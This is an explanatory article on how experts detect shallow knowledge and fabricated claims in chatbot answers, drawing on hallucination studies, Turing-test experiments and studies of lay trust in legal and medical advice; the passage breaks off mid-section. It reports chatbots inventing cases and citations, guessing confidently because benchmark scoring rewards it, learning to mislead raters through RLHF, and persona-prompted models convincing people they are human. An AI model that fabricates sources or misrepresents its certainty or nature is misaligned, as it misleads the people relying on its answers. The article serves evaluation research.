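# How expert interrogators detect shallow knowledge and fabrication in conversational AI

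## What an expert looks for in a chatbot's answers

Chatbots answer questions on almost any subject in fluent prose that reads much the same whether the content is right or wrong. An expert in the subject can find out which it is by asking the chatbot to apply what it has just explained, asking for specific details, and looking up the sources it gives. The expert is mainly looking for shallow knowledge (correct statements that the chatbot cannot apply) and fabrication (invented details that it presents as fact).

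An invented exchange shows both. A man suing in an American court over the sale of a tractor asks a chatbot whether his sister may testify that she heard the seller say on the phone, "I accept your offer." The chatbot explains that hearsay is a statement made outside court and offered to prove that what it asserts is true, and that courts generally exclude it. It concludes that the judge will exclude the sister's testimony because she would be repeating a statement made outside court. It adds that since 1991 judges have allowed an exception when two people overheard the words, and cites a federal appeals decision, Harlan v. Brightwater Farm Supply, with a volume and page number. The man finds the answer clear and well sourced and drops his sister from his witness list.

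A trial lawyer reads the same answer and finds three errors. The answer defines hearsay correctly, but the definition does not cover this case. Saying the words made the contract, whatever the seller privately thought, so the sister is not repeating them to prove that anything he said was true. The two-listener exception does not exist. The decision it cites does not exist either, and the lawyer finds nothing under that name when searching for it.

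The misapplied rule is a sign of shallow knowledge, which is the ability to state or define something correctly without being able to apply it, set its limits or work out what follows from it. A good lawyer might also slip once, so an examiner needs several such failures before concluding that the system's knowledge is shallow. The exception and the court decision are fabrications, which are specific claims, details, quotations or sources that the system presents as fact but that nothing supports. Researchers more often call this hallucination.

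Shallow knowledge is easy to miss in a chatbot because people who can define a concept can usually apply it too. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains that exams work on students because people misunderstand a concept in a small number of predictable ways, which a few well-chosen questions can rule out. If a chatbot misunderstands it in ways no person would, correct answers to the same questions prove much less. In the paper's tests, seven models defined 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. Even when the definition was correct, the models misjudged whether an example fitted the concept in just over a quarter of cases (guessing would be wrong in half), and they failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example. GPT-4o, for instance, explained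 the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly and then wrote lines that did not rhyme. All seven models are now old and the rates are out of date, but the gap between defining and applying is still worth testing for.

Other faults look similar but need separate names. If the chatbot had miscounted the days to a filing deadline, that would be an ordinary mistake of reasoning. If it had stated a rule that the legislature repealed last spring, the information would be outdated, but it would once have had support. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) make roughly these distinctions in *HALLUHARD*, a test built on long technical conversations, and also set aside cases where a search tool fetches the wrong document. Other researchers count a miscounted letter in a word as a hallucination, so two published hallucination rates may differ partly because the researchers were counting different things.

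Deliberate deception is also different, because it requires an intention to mislead. Shao (2025) argues in *New sources of inaccuracy?* that current systems produce falsehoods without this intention, and therefore treats hallucination as a distinct kind of misinformation. Her opening example is Google's AI Overview, which in February 2025 repeated an April Fool's story about microscopic bees that power computers. This was not fabrication under the definition above, because a source did contain the claim. The error was relying on that source. An examiner who sees only the answers cannot establish whether a system intended to mislead, but can score an unsupported claim without knowing this.

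### How a model comes to guess

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the system picks one. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* (Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev, 2026) describes two stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token using a huge body of existing text. That text ends at a date called the knowledge cutoff. In the later stage, developers train the model to be an assistant that follows instructions, often with the help of human feedback.

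No step in this procedure looks up a fact. When the tractor answer reached the point where a lawyer would name a case, the most likely continuation had the form of a case name, so the system produced one. It produces real and invented citations in the same way and presents them with equal confidence. The model may still hold information about its own accuracy that its answers leave out. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews evidence that larger models can estimate fairly well whether they are right on multiple-choice and true/false items. It is unclear, then, why a system with some measure of its own uncertainty so seldom reports it.

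The best-known explanation of why chatbots fabricate comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), three of whose four authors worked at OpenAI. They asked a leading open model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Their explanation has two parts, one for each stage of training.

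The part on pre-training is mathematical. Suppose that someone gives the model a mixture of statements, half of them true and half false, and uses the model's own probabilities to sort them: a statement counts as valid if its probability exceeds a set threshold. The authors prove that a model which sorts badly must also generate errors:

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{sort}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

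Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_sort is the share of the mixture that it sorts wrongly. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and the threshold is 1/|E|. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the real frequencies at that threshold, and ordinary pre-training tends to keep it small. For birthdays the fraction |V|/|E| is also small, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the guaranteed error rate depends mainly on err_sort. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn, but birthdays follow no pattern. If the training text did not contain a person's birthday, the model's sorting of true dates from false is close to chance, err_sort approaches one half, and the guaranteed error rate approaches 100%.

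A companion result, which is easier to apply, is that the error rate on arbitrary facts of this kind after pre-training should be at least about the share of them that occur exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays occur once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. It is unlikely to get Einstein's birthday wrong, because that date appears so often, but it could easily get wrong one that appeared only in a single obituary. This is the main reason an expert asks about real but rarely discussed matters.

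The theory explains fabricated references less well. Authors publicise their work, so a typical book or article appears many times in the training text, and by this reasoning models ought to cite it correctly. Yet references have been a prominent source of fabrication. In the same team's peer-reviewed follow-up in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database would. That is plausible, but it differs from the explanation about rare facts, and the lower bound does not predict it.

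The second part of the argument explains why later training only partly corrects these errors. Developers choose and tune models by their scores on standard tests, most of which give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, a reply in which the system says it does not know or cannot confirm. For example, two systems taking a 100-question test might each know 60 of the answers and have a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the other 40. The system that guesses scores 70 on average and makes 30 false statements. The one that abstains makes none but ranks lower, with 60. If each wrong answer lost a point, the abstaining system would rank higher, with 60 points to the other's 40.

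Real scores show the same thing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model wins on accuracy alone, but subtracting a point for each error would give it −51 per hundred questions and the newer model −4. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed likewise gave no credit for abstaining.

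The arithmetic is sound, but it is harder to show that test scores are why fabrication persists, because developers do not publish how each score influenced each decision. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) offers some experimental support. It reports that when models were rewarded during training for saying "I don't know," moderate rewards cut wrong answers significantly without severe damage to performance, particularly in larger models. So the incentive does change the behaviour, at least when it is built directly into training. But tests are probably not the only source of the pressure. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who compare answers during training often prefer a confident, fluent one to a hedged one, and the model learns to supply what they prefer. New scoring rules on the leaderboards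 would not change that preference.

An obvious way to reduce guessing is to tell the system the penalty for a wrong answer. In the 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues tested this on four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, using the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. The models abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. Under rules equivalent to losing three or nine points for each error, all four scored below zero, the score for declining every question. Asking a chatbot to answer only when sure can therefore reduce guessing, but an examiner should still expect some.

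Fabrication is not inevitable in every system. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid it on all inputs. Kalai and colleagues answer claims of this sort with a simple counterexample, a program that has a fixed list of questions and answers, a calculator, and "I don't know" for everything else. This program never fabricates, but hardly anyone would use it. In practice, fabrication is a problem in systems that people expect to answer nearly everything.

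### What web search changes

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, which nearly removes the problem for simple look-up questions. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 with search reaches 95.1% on SimpleQA, close to the highest achievable score given the faulty questions in the set. A short factual question with one well-documented answer is therefore a weak test of such a system.

Search reduces hallucination on harder material but does not eliminate it. The HALLUHARD test consists of 950 conversations on law, medical guidelines, research questions and programming, and many of its questions concern niche material. Claude Opus 4.5, in the strongest configuration tested, had a hallucination rate of about 60% without search and about 30% with it. The test is deliberately difficult, so neither figure is an estimate for everyday use. The remaining hallucinations were largely claims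 attached to real sources that did not support them. Sharpton and colleagues describe search tools as "relocating the verification problem rather than dissolving it."

In the tractor case, a chatbot with search would probably have cited a real decision on hearsay, but the lawyer would still have had to read it to check whether it supported the answer. Search also does little to prevent the misapplied rule, because the chatbot already had the right definition. When a search finds nothing, the incentive to guess returns, since a test that gives no credit for abstaining still favours a guess.

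### Measuring what a person catches

The lawyer in the example was a rater, someone who judges finished answers and cannot ask questions. An interrogator questions the system and chooses each follow-up based on the last answer. As an interrogator, the lawyer could have asked exactly what the seller's words would be evidence of, and watched whether the chatbot corrected itself or defended its ruling. Universities question students this way in the viva voce, the oral examination that Alan Turing mentioned in 1950 as a check on parrot-fashion learning.

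Measuring a person's skill at either job takes two numbers. The detection rate is the share of errors the person catches. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct claims the person marks as errors. A high detection rate doesn't show skill by itself, because anyone can reach 100% by marking every claim as false.

Suppose a set of answers contains 100 claims, 20 of them wrong. One reader marks 16 of the wrong claims and 8 of the 80 correct ones, for a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. A second reader marks 10 of the wrong claims and one correct one, for rates of 50% and about 1%. The second reader may be just as able to tell right from wrong, but more reluctant to mark a claim as wrong.

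Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime," separates the ability from the readiness:

$$d' = z(\text{detection rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 10% becomes −1.28. The first reader's d′ is 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1. The cautious reader's is about 2.2, practically the same. A third reader who marks 80% of the wrong claims and also 80% of the correct ones has a d′ of zero, which is chance, in spite of a detection rate equal to the first reader's. (Medical writers use "sensitivity" for what is here the detection rate, which causes some confusion when doctors do the rating.)

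An examination follows a fairly fixed order. The organisers first choose the form of the test, since testing whether a chatbot can pass for human requires a different design from testing whether it knows any law. They then decide who will ask and who will judge, and write the questions. The interrogators challenge the answers with follow-up questions, and someone checks every source the system cited. Scoring follows, using a rule for abstentions that everyone agreed on beforehand. Comparison between systems, examiners or fields comes last, because it requires all the earlier choices to have been the same on both sides.

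## Deciding whether a Turing test can measure expertise

In the Turing test, the best-known way of examining a machine by conversation, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Someone who wants to know whether a chatbot understands contract law could run this test with the chatbot and a lawyer. Whether the result would show anything about the chatbot's understanding of contract law depends mostly on who asks the questions and who the human witness is.

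### Turing's game and his oral examination

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, started from a guessing game for three people. An interrogator puts written questions to a man and a woman, both out of sight, to find out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often. He offered this as a substitute for the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss. Most later versions pair a machine with a person, and both claim to be the human.

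Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play the imitation game so well that "an average interrogator" would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. He did not ask for a skilled interrogator. Others have since treated his forecast as a pass mark. For example, *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 2003) quotes the computer scientist Jim Gray's list of research goals, which includes winning the game 30% of the time.

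Two years later, Turing was more explicit about the judges in a discussion with a mathematician, a philosopher and a neurosurgeon, which the BBC recorded in January 1952. IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* describes how the discussion came about. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, quotes Turing's requirement that the machine fool a considerable part of a jury "who should not be expert about machines." This excludes people who know how computers behave and might catch one through some quirk of its workings, but a test by experts in other subjects, such as lawyers or chemists, could still follow Turing's rule.

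The 1950 paper also describes a kind of questioning that suits an expert better. Turing observed that the viva voce, an oral exam that checks whether someone understands a subject or has learned it parrot-fashion, is the same game without the human competitor. In his example, the witness has written a sonnet that begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the witness replies that it wouldn't scan. The interrogator then suggests "a winter's day", which does scan, but the witness objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the interrogator points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the witness answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Each question builds on the previous answer, so a student who had only memorised a note on the sonnet would probably run out of prepared answers by the second question.

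Rapaport doubts that such answers deserve trust when they come from a language model, because a system's explanation of why it wrote something may be an after-the-fact rationalisation. He cites the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, who asked ChatGPT why it had used female pronouns for Vera T. Sós in a translation and got the answer that Vera is a woman's name. The doubt is reasonable for claims about the system's own workings, which the examiner cannot inspect. But "It wouldn't scan" is a claim about the line, and the examiner can check it by counting syllables, since "a spring day" leaves the line one short. An expert can therefore use the viva on a chatbot as long as the questions ask for reasons based on the subject matter.

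An interrogator in Turing's imitation game has to find out who is human, while the examiner in a viva already knows who is answering and wants to find out how much they understand.

### Friendly conversation and aggressive probing

Rapaport argues that an examiner with no human competitor to compare the machine with still makes a comparison mentally, and that this comparison depends on how the examiner asks questions. He builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's contrast between "friendly conversation" and "aggressive probing." In friendly conversation, an ordinary person talks with the system, perhaps only once, and either cannot tell it from a human or has no interest in doing so. This judge, whom Rapaport calls credulous, implicitly compares the system with other ordinary people, and the system passes.

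In aggressive probing, an expert on AI runs a sophisticated experiment to look for the features that experts consider part of intelligence. The implicit control is an ideally intelligent human with most or all of those features. Rapaport finds that such incredulous judges have not generally accepted current models as intelligent by that standard. The same chatbot can therefore pass with one judge and fail with another, though neither has made a mistake. Rapaport compares this to a televised cooking contest, where a judge who hates blue cheese will mark down a dish that another judge loves. He would rather ask whether a system has consistently passed many tests with many judges than whether it has passed "the" Turing test.

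The man with the tractor was a credulous judge. He compared the chatbot's answer with what a helpful, knowledgeable person might say, and found it good enough. The lawyer compared it with what a competent lawyer would have written. The lawyer's comparison is better for measuring expertise, but its control is an imaginary lawyer, and nobody has checked how well real ones would do. An examiner who expects an ideal answer to every question will fail the chatbot, and would perhaps fail most colleagues too.

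### What lay interrogators ask about

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran the game with ordinary people. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 paid participants from the research platform Prolific. Each person played four rounds as interrogator and four as human witness. The interrogator chatted with a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes, in messages of at most 300 characters, then picked the human and gave a reason.

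All the language models received an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with some background on the game and recent news. Two of them also played in a second version with the persona of a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. The fourth system was ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, included to check that the interrogators could detect a machine at all. The win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator chose the machine as the human.

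| Machine witness | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with a fifteen-minute limit and 205 new participants, who exchanged nearly three times as many messages. GPT-5 with the persona won 59% of its games, LLaMa-3.1 won 56% and ELIZA won 17%. Both models in the first table would have passed Gray's 30% mark overall even without a persona. Jones and Bergen set a harder standard, that interrogators must do no better than guessing, and the models needed the persona to meet it reliably.

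These are solid results about passing for human, but they depended little on knowledge. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's writing style (27%) or how the conversation went (23%), and many reported only a gut feeling.

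When knowledge did affect a verdict, it often made the witness seem less human. Verdicts based on something the witness did not know were among the most accurate. One interrogator, for example, remarked that a witness had missed "something that any AI should know." Some interrogators judged ELIZA human because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models won by making mistakes as a human would, and that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

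Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time. If they could find no difference between the model and a person, they would have chosen the model half the time, so they evidently noticed a difference and mistook it for a sign of humanity. Jones and Bergen explain that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human, which a model can do better than a real person. Interrogators who don't expect people to know much will therefore favor a witness who seems ignorant.

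### When the judge misses the difference

A judge may fail to tell a machine's answers from a person's for two reasons. The answers may contain nothing that reveals their source, in which case no judge could do better than chance, or they may contain a trace that the judge misses. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, call the first a failure of encoding and the second a failure of readout, and designed an experiment to tell the two apart.

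Researchers collected answers from people and from GPT models to questions about short stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding. Judges then read a story with one human answer and one model answer, and had to identify either the human's or the machine's. More than 3,800 people took part. The judges could not ask questions of their own, so the experiment cannot show what an interrogator would have learned from a follow-up question.

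To test whether the trace existed, the researchers gave a simple statistical model measurements of each answer, such as length, typing errors, punctuation and repetition. It identified the source correctly 98% of the time for GPT-4's answers and about 93% of the time for GPT-5's. GPT-5 wrote more like a person, but its answers still contained plenty of evidence of their source. Human judges used less of that evidence than they did with GPT-4. Their sensitivity fell from 1.36 to 0.77 when they looked for the machine's answer, and from 1.10 to 0.27, only a little better than guessing, when they looked for the human's. When GPT-5 judged the same kind of pairs, it scored 2.09 and 2.01 on the two tasks.

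So people were missing a real difference. When asked to find the human's answer, GPT-4 had a negative sensitivity (−1.11), because it took longer answers to be human when they were more often the machine's. It detected a difference but misinterpreted it, much as the interrogators seem to have done with GPT-4.5.

The same distinction applies to expertise. If an examiner cannot tell a chatbot's legal advice from a lawyer's, the two may be equally good, or the examiner may be unable to see what is wrong with one of them. In the tractor case, the client would have reported no difference, but the lawyer found three errors. When judges who do not know the subject find no difference, their result does not show which explanation is correct. Judges who do find a difference may not have learned anything about the chatbot's knowledge either. GPT-5's best clues were punctuation, repetition and typing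 errors, none of which shows whether an answer is right.

In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave automatic judges 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's conversations and found signs of the machine that human judges had missed. Claude Opus 4.6 picked out the human witness in 78% of pairs, and GPTZero, a commercial detector that works from the probability of each token, did so in 89%, compared with 55% for human judges. (Some of the judging models were newer than the ones they judged and may have been trained on their output, so the gap could be smaller with current witnesses.) Opus's accuracy fell from 96% to 59% when the machine had a persona. Personas did not much affect GPTZero's accuracy, but it caught ELIZA only 59% of the time, while Opus caught it every time. Since GPTZero recognises modern language models by their word statistics and has trouble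 with a program from the 1960s, it is clearly not measuring how much either one knows.

In Jones and Bergen's exit survey, neither self-reported knowledge of language models nor frequency of chatbot use had a consistent effect on interrogators' accuracy, a finding that Hager and colleagues repeat. Zhao and colleagues found that frequent users had an advantage only when they were looking for GPT-5's answer rather than the human's. Neither team recruited specialists. Jones and Bergen propose testing experts in AI or psychology next, and their survey of students and online workers cannot show how a trained examiner would do. It does suggest that organisers should not choose interrogators on the basis of daily ChatGPT use.

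### Tests with specialists

Specialists have tried versions of the test since the 1970s. In 1972 the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues published a test of PARRY, a program that imitated a patient with paranoia. Psychiatrists interviewed PARRY and real patients by teletype and rated how paranoid each seemed. Other psychiatrists then read transcripts and tried to identify the real patients, and they were right about half the time.

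These judges were experts in the behaviour that PARRY imitated, yet they could not tell the program from real patients. A paranoid patient may dodge a question, change the subject or turn hostile, so a program that cannot process a question can do the same without revealing that it is a program. The result supports the claim that PARRY resembled a patient, but PARRY had no knowledge of psychiatry for the psychiatrists to test.

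Lay judges can mistake a human expert for a machine, as happened at the first Loebner contest, a Turing test competition held in Boston in 1991. Each witness, human or machine, kept to a single topic. Cynthia Clay, a human expert, answered questions on Shakespeare, and three of the ten judges took her for a machine. Stuart Shieber reported in his 1994 account that at least one of them did so because the judge thought no human would know that much about Shakespeare. The winning program's topic was "whimsical conversation", where an irrelevant reply can pass for wit, and half of the judges took it for human.

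Harry Collins, a sociologist who had studied gravitational-wave physicists for decades, took the machine's role in a version of the Turing test that he and his colleagues published in 2006. He and a gravitational-wave physicist each wrote answers to seven technical questions about the field, and nine physicists who worked in it compared the two sets. Seven could not decide which set was the physicist's, and two picked Collins's. Collins had what he calls "interactional expertise," the ability to talk about a field as its specialists do without being able to do their work.

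This experiment is the most troubling of the three for anyone who hopes to measure expertise by imitation. The judges knew the subject, the control was a real physicist, and a man who could not do the research passed. He was hardly ignorant, of course. Decades of conversation had taught him a great deal about how physicists reason, and the questions did not require him to calculate anything or design an instrument. But the gap between talking and doing is close to the gap between defining and applying that makes shallow knowledge hard to see in a chatbot, and a language model learns from a great deal of specialists' writing. (A later test, in which philosophers tried to tell Dennett's own answers from a language model's, belongs with the comparison of expert and lay examiners.)

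Feigenbaum, who spent much of his career building programs that reason like specialists, proposed a version of the test for expertise in 2003. He objected that Turing's version requires the judge to combine the many dimensions of human intelligence into one judgement, so he narrowed the test to a professional field. The judge, a leading practitioner in that field, questions a computer and another leading practitioner, setting problems and asking for explanations and theories as one might with a colleague, and then tries to tell which is which. The contest covers three fields of science, engineering or medicine, and the computer succeeds if the judge in at least one of them cannot reliably tell it from the human.

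### Whether experts can repair the test

One argument against using a Turing test to measure expertise is that a witness can do better by feigning ignorance. Turing recognized that an interrogator might identify a machine by its accuracy in arithmetic, and he replied that the machine would deliberately make mistakes. In one of his sample exchanges, the witness is asked to add 34957 to 70764, pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621. The correct sum is 105721. Turing does not mention the error and may not have intended it, but an interrogator would take both the pause and the mistake as signs of a human, while an arithmetic examiner would mark the answer wrong. A test that rewards witnesses for hiding knowledge, or for lacking it, is a poor way to rank them by how much they know.

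Real expertise can also make a contestant fail the test, as it did for Clay. A chatbot that explained the hearsay rule perfectly in two seconds would likewise reveal that it was a machine. Turing described a related objection as "very strong", namely that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He replied that we need not worry about this if a machine does pass. That is fair, but he concedes that failing proves little, and an examiner of expertise needs failure to indicate a lack of expertise.

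Using experts as both the interrogators and the control solves much of this problem. Suppose that trial lawyers question a chatbot and another trial lawyer, and ask both whether the sister may testify. The chatbot will stand out if it pretends not to know, because the other witness does know, or if it recites the definition of hearsay and then misapplies it. Shakespeare scholars would have expected a colleague to know the plays as Clay did, and might have been suspicious if she hadn't. Including a real expert also shows how often competent people get the same questions wrong, which an examiner can't learn by comparing the chatbot with an imagined ideal.

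Even after the repair, the expert may identify the chatbot by its punctuation or speed, without testing its knowledge of the law. Organisers can delay replies and have an editor remove typing errors and even out the punctuation, although editing is practical only when the answers are written in advance. A better remedy is to ask which witness understands the subject better instead of which is the machine, since an expert can answer that even when the machine is obvious. The expert will also find it hard to catch a well-made fabrication in a five-minute conversation. The invented case *Harlan v. Brightwater Farm Supply* looks real, and a lawyer who has not heard of it may suppose that the witness knows something they don't.

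Collins's result suggests asking for work that requires more than fluent talk, such as a calculation or a ruling on unfamiliar facts. It also suggests adding a well-read amateur as a third witness, to serve as a baseline as ELIZA did for Jones and Bergen. If the experts cannot tell the amateur from their colleague, their failure to tell the chatbot from their colleague is little evidence that the chatbot has expertise.

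The number of judges also matters, because a pass depends on finding no difference, and a small panel can easily miss one. If each of nine experts had a 70% chance of identifying the chatbot, there would still be about a 27% chance that five or fewer of them identified it, and the organisers might report that the panel was guessing. A pass is convincing only if the test had enough judges and questions to detect a difference.

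### Matching the design to the claim

The organisers should therefore start with the conclusion they hope to draw, and choose a design that could support it.

| Claim | Who judges | What the chatbot is compared with |
|---|---|---|
| It can pass for a person in a short chat | Lay interrogators, who try to pick the human | An ordinary person, with ELIZA or a similar program as a check |
| It can pass for a specialist in conversation | Specialist interrogators, who try to pick their colleague | A specialist, with a well-read amateur as a check |
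| It understands the subject | A specialist interrogator, who marks understanding in a viva | Specialists who take the same viva |
| Its facts and sources are sound | Raters with time to look things up | The sources themselves |

A result from one row does not support the claim in another. Jones and Bergen's 73% is good evidence for the claim in the first row. A developer who reports that doctors could not tell its chatbot from a colleague has evidence for the second row, but whether that result shows the chatbot could handle an unusual patient depends on what the doctors asked. The client with the tractor needed evidence for the third and fourth rows, because he wanted to know whether his sister could testify and whether the case existed, not whether his adviser was human.

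An examiner who knows that a machine is taking the viva may mark it more harshly or more generously than they would a person. The organisers can reduce this bias by having several specialists take the same viva over the same text link, without telling the examiner which sessions are with the chatbot. This restores the hidden human competitor from Turing's test. The examiner will often guess anyway, and should record the guess after marking so that the organisers can check whether suspected machines scored lower than their answers deserved.

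## Choosing between expert and lay examiners

Specialists are expensive and hard to recruit, whereas hundreds of people on a research platform will read a chatbot's answers for a few dollars each. Before choosing the cheaper option, organisers need to know how laypeople judge answers they cannot check and how many more errors a specialist would catch.

### Why fluent answers persuade

The man with the tractor could not check the ruling on hearsay, so he judged the answer by its clarity, confident tone and precise citation. This shortcut is reasonable with human advisers, because someone who writes clearly and in detail about hearsay has usually studied it. It fails with a chatbot because its wrong answers are as fluent as its correct ones.

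People can find a statement more believable simply because it is easy to read. In 1999 the psychologists Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance, and the others at about chance. People have also approved flawed chatbot answers that were assertive, flattering or long, according to earlier work cited in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). A common explanation in psychology is that people examine an argument closely only when they have the motivation and mental energy, and otherwise rely on simple cues such as its length or the attractiveness of the source.

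Training in another subject does not protect an examiner from being fooled by fluent nonsense. In an experiment that Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly published in 1973, an actor posing as "Dr. Myron L. Fox", an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour, lectured on game theory in the education of physicians. The researchers had coached him to fill the lecture and question period with double talk, invented words, contradictions and conclusions that did not follow, mixed with jokes and unrelated references. Eleven psychiatrists, psychologists and social-work educators heard him at a conference, and two more groups totalling 44 people watched a recording. Most of their ratings were favourable, nobody detected the hoax, and one person claimed to have read Fox's publications.

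The experiment had no genuine lecture for comparison, and favourable ratings may have meant only that people enjoyed themselves. When Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad repeated it with students in 2014, using the original recording, the ratings were again favourable, but students asked directly whether they had learned anything did not generally think they had. An examiner should therefore ask raters about specific claims, not for an overall impression. Still, the first audience were educated professionals who could question the speaker, and they did not detect the deception. They knew psychiatry, not game theory, so they could not judge his replies any better than his lecture. A chatbot's answer is harder to recognise as unreliable than Fox's lecture, because most of the answer is usually correct.

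### Trust in legal and medical advice

Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers*, tested whether laypeople would act on a chatbot's legal advice. They wrote 18 questions about British traffic, planning and property law, modelled on real ones from an online forum. GPT-4o answered all of them, and three lawyers each answered the questions in one area. Participants on Prolific rated, from 1 to 9, how confident they would feel acting on each piece of advice.

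Fifty participants who did not know who had written the advice rated the chatbot's advice 7.23 on average and the lawyers' 6.74. In a repeat with 78 new participants, the averages were 7.08 and 6.82. Another fifty knew the source and rated the two about equally (7.42 and 7.30). The preference for the chatbot's advice is therefore small, and it was reliable only when the source was hidden. In a third experiment, 110 people tried to identify which advice came from a lawyer. Given one text of each kind, they would have ranked the lawyer's as more lawyer-like 59% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

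The chatbot's advice was shorter than the lawyers' (124 words on average against 170) and harder to read ("very difficult" on a standard readability index, against "difficult"), so neither length nor ease of reading explains the preference. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have mistaken complexity for quality. They also point out that lawyers hedge, partly because a client can sue them, while chatbots tend to sound sure. They didn't test either idea. Persuasive cues evidently vary from one text to another, so organisers can't solve the problem just by making all the answers equally long.

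The study did not assess whether the advice was correct, so it does not show that participants trusted the wrong adviser. But one pair of answers shows what a layperson might miss. A homeowner writes that the council has refused planning permission for a metal fence and insists on plain timber. The chatbot cites two statutes and advises complying with the council. The lawyer begins by saying that a fence within certain height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its material or colour, unless the property is listed or lies in a protected area. Someone who does not know planning law has no reason to notice that the chatbot accepted the homeowner's assumption that the fence needed permission, and may find the chatbot's answer more responsive.

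In medicine, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) did include a judgement of accuracy. *NEJM AI* published it in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. The researchers took 150 questions and doctors' replies from a telemedicine site and had GPT-3, by now a very old model, answer the same questions. Four physicians graded the model's answers, which the researchers sorted into high accuracy (56%) and low accuracy (44%). Ninety-six laypeople rated a selection of the answers without knowing their source.

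| Answers | Judged valid | Trustworthiness (1–5) | Would follow the advice (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctors | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

The differences between the low-accuracy answers and the doctors' were not statistically reliable, so the safest reading is that laypeople rated the two about the same. Participants also found the model's answers easier to understand, although the texts did not differ reliably in length or readability score. Some of the doctors had typed carelessly. One reply about taping an injured finger contains "iif" and "circulaiton", and a reader could easily take these typos as a sign of carelessness about medicine.

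An answer was labelled "low accuracy" even if one physician called it accurate and the other three said "maybe." Three of these four physicians also graded the doctors' replies, knowing which answers came from the AI, and rated the AI's significantly less accurate. Six other physicians who did not know the source found no significant difference. Either the informed graders were too harsh or the uninformed ones missed errors, and the study does not show which. Laypeople may therefore have been somewhat less gullible than the title implies. The difference between the two groups of physicians is a reason for organisers to hide the source from expert raters too.

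### How much more experts catch

Agarwal, Jin and colleagues (2024) compared experts and laypeople directly in *MedHalu* by having both judge the same answers to health questions. They instructed GPT-3.5 to write plausible but wrong answers to questions from three existing collections, and about a quarter of the 2,077 answers in the final set contained no error. Each group had six people, and the experts had at least a first degree in health or medicine. Three people from each group judged whether each answer in a sample of 100 contained a hallucination.

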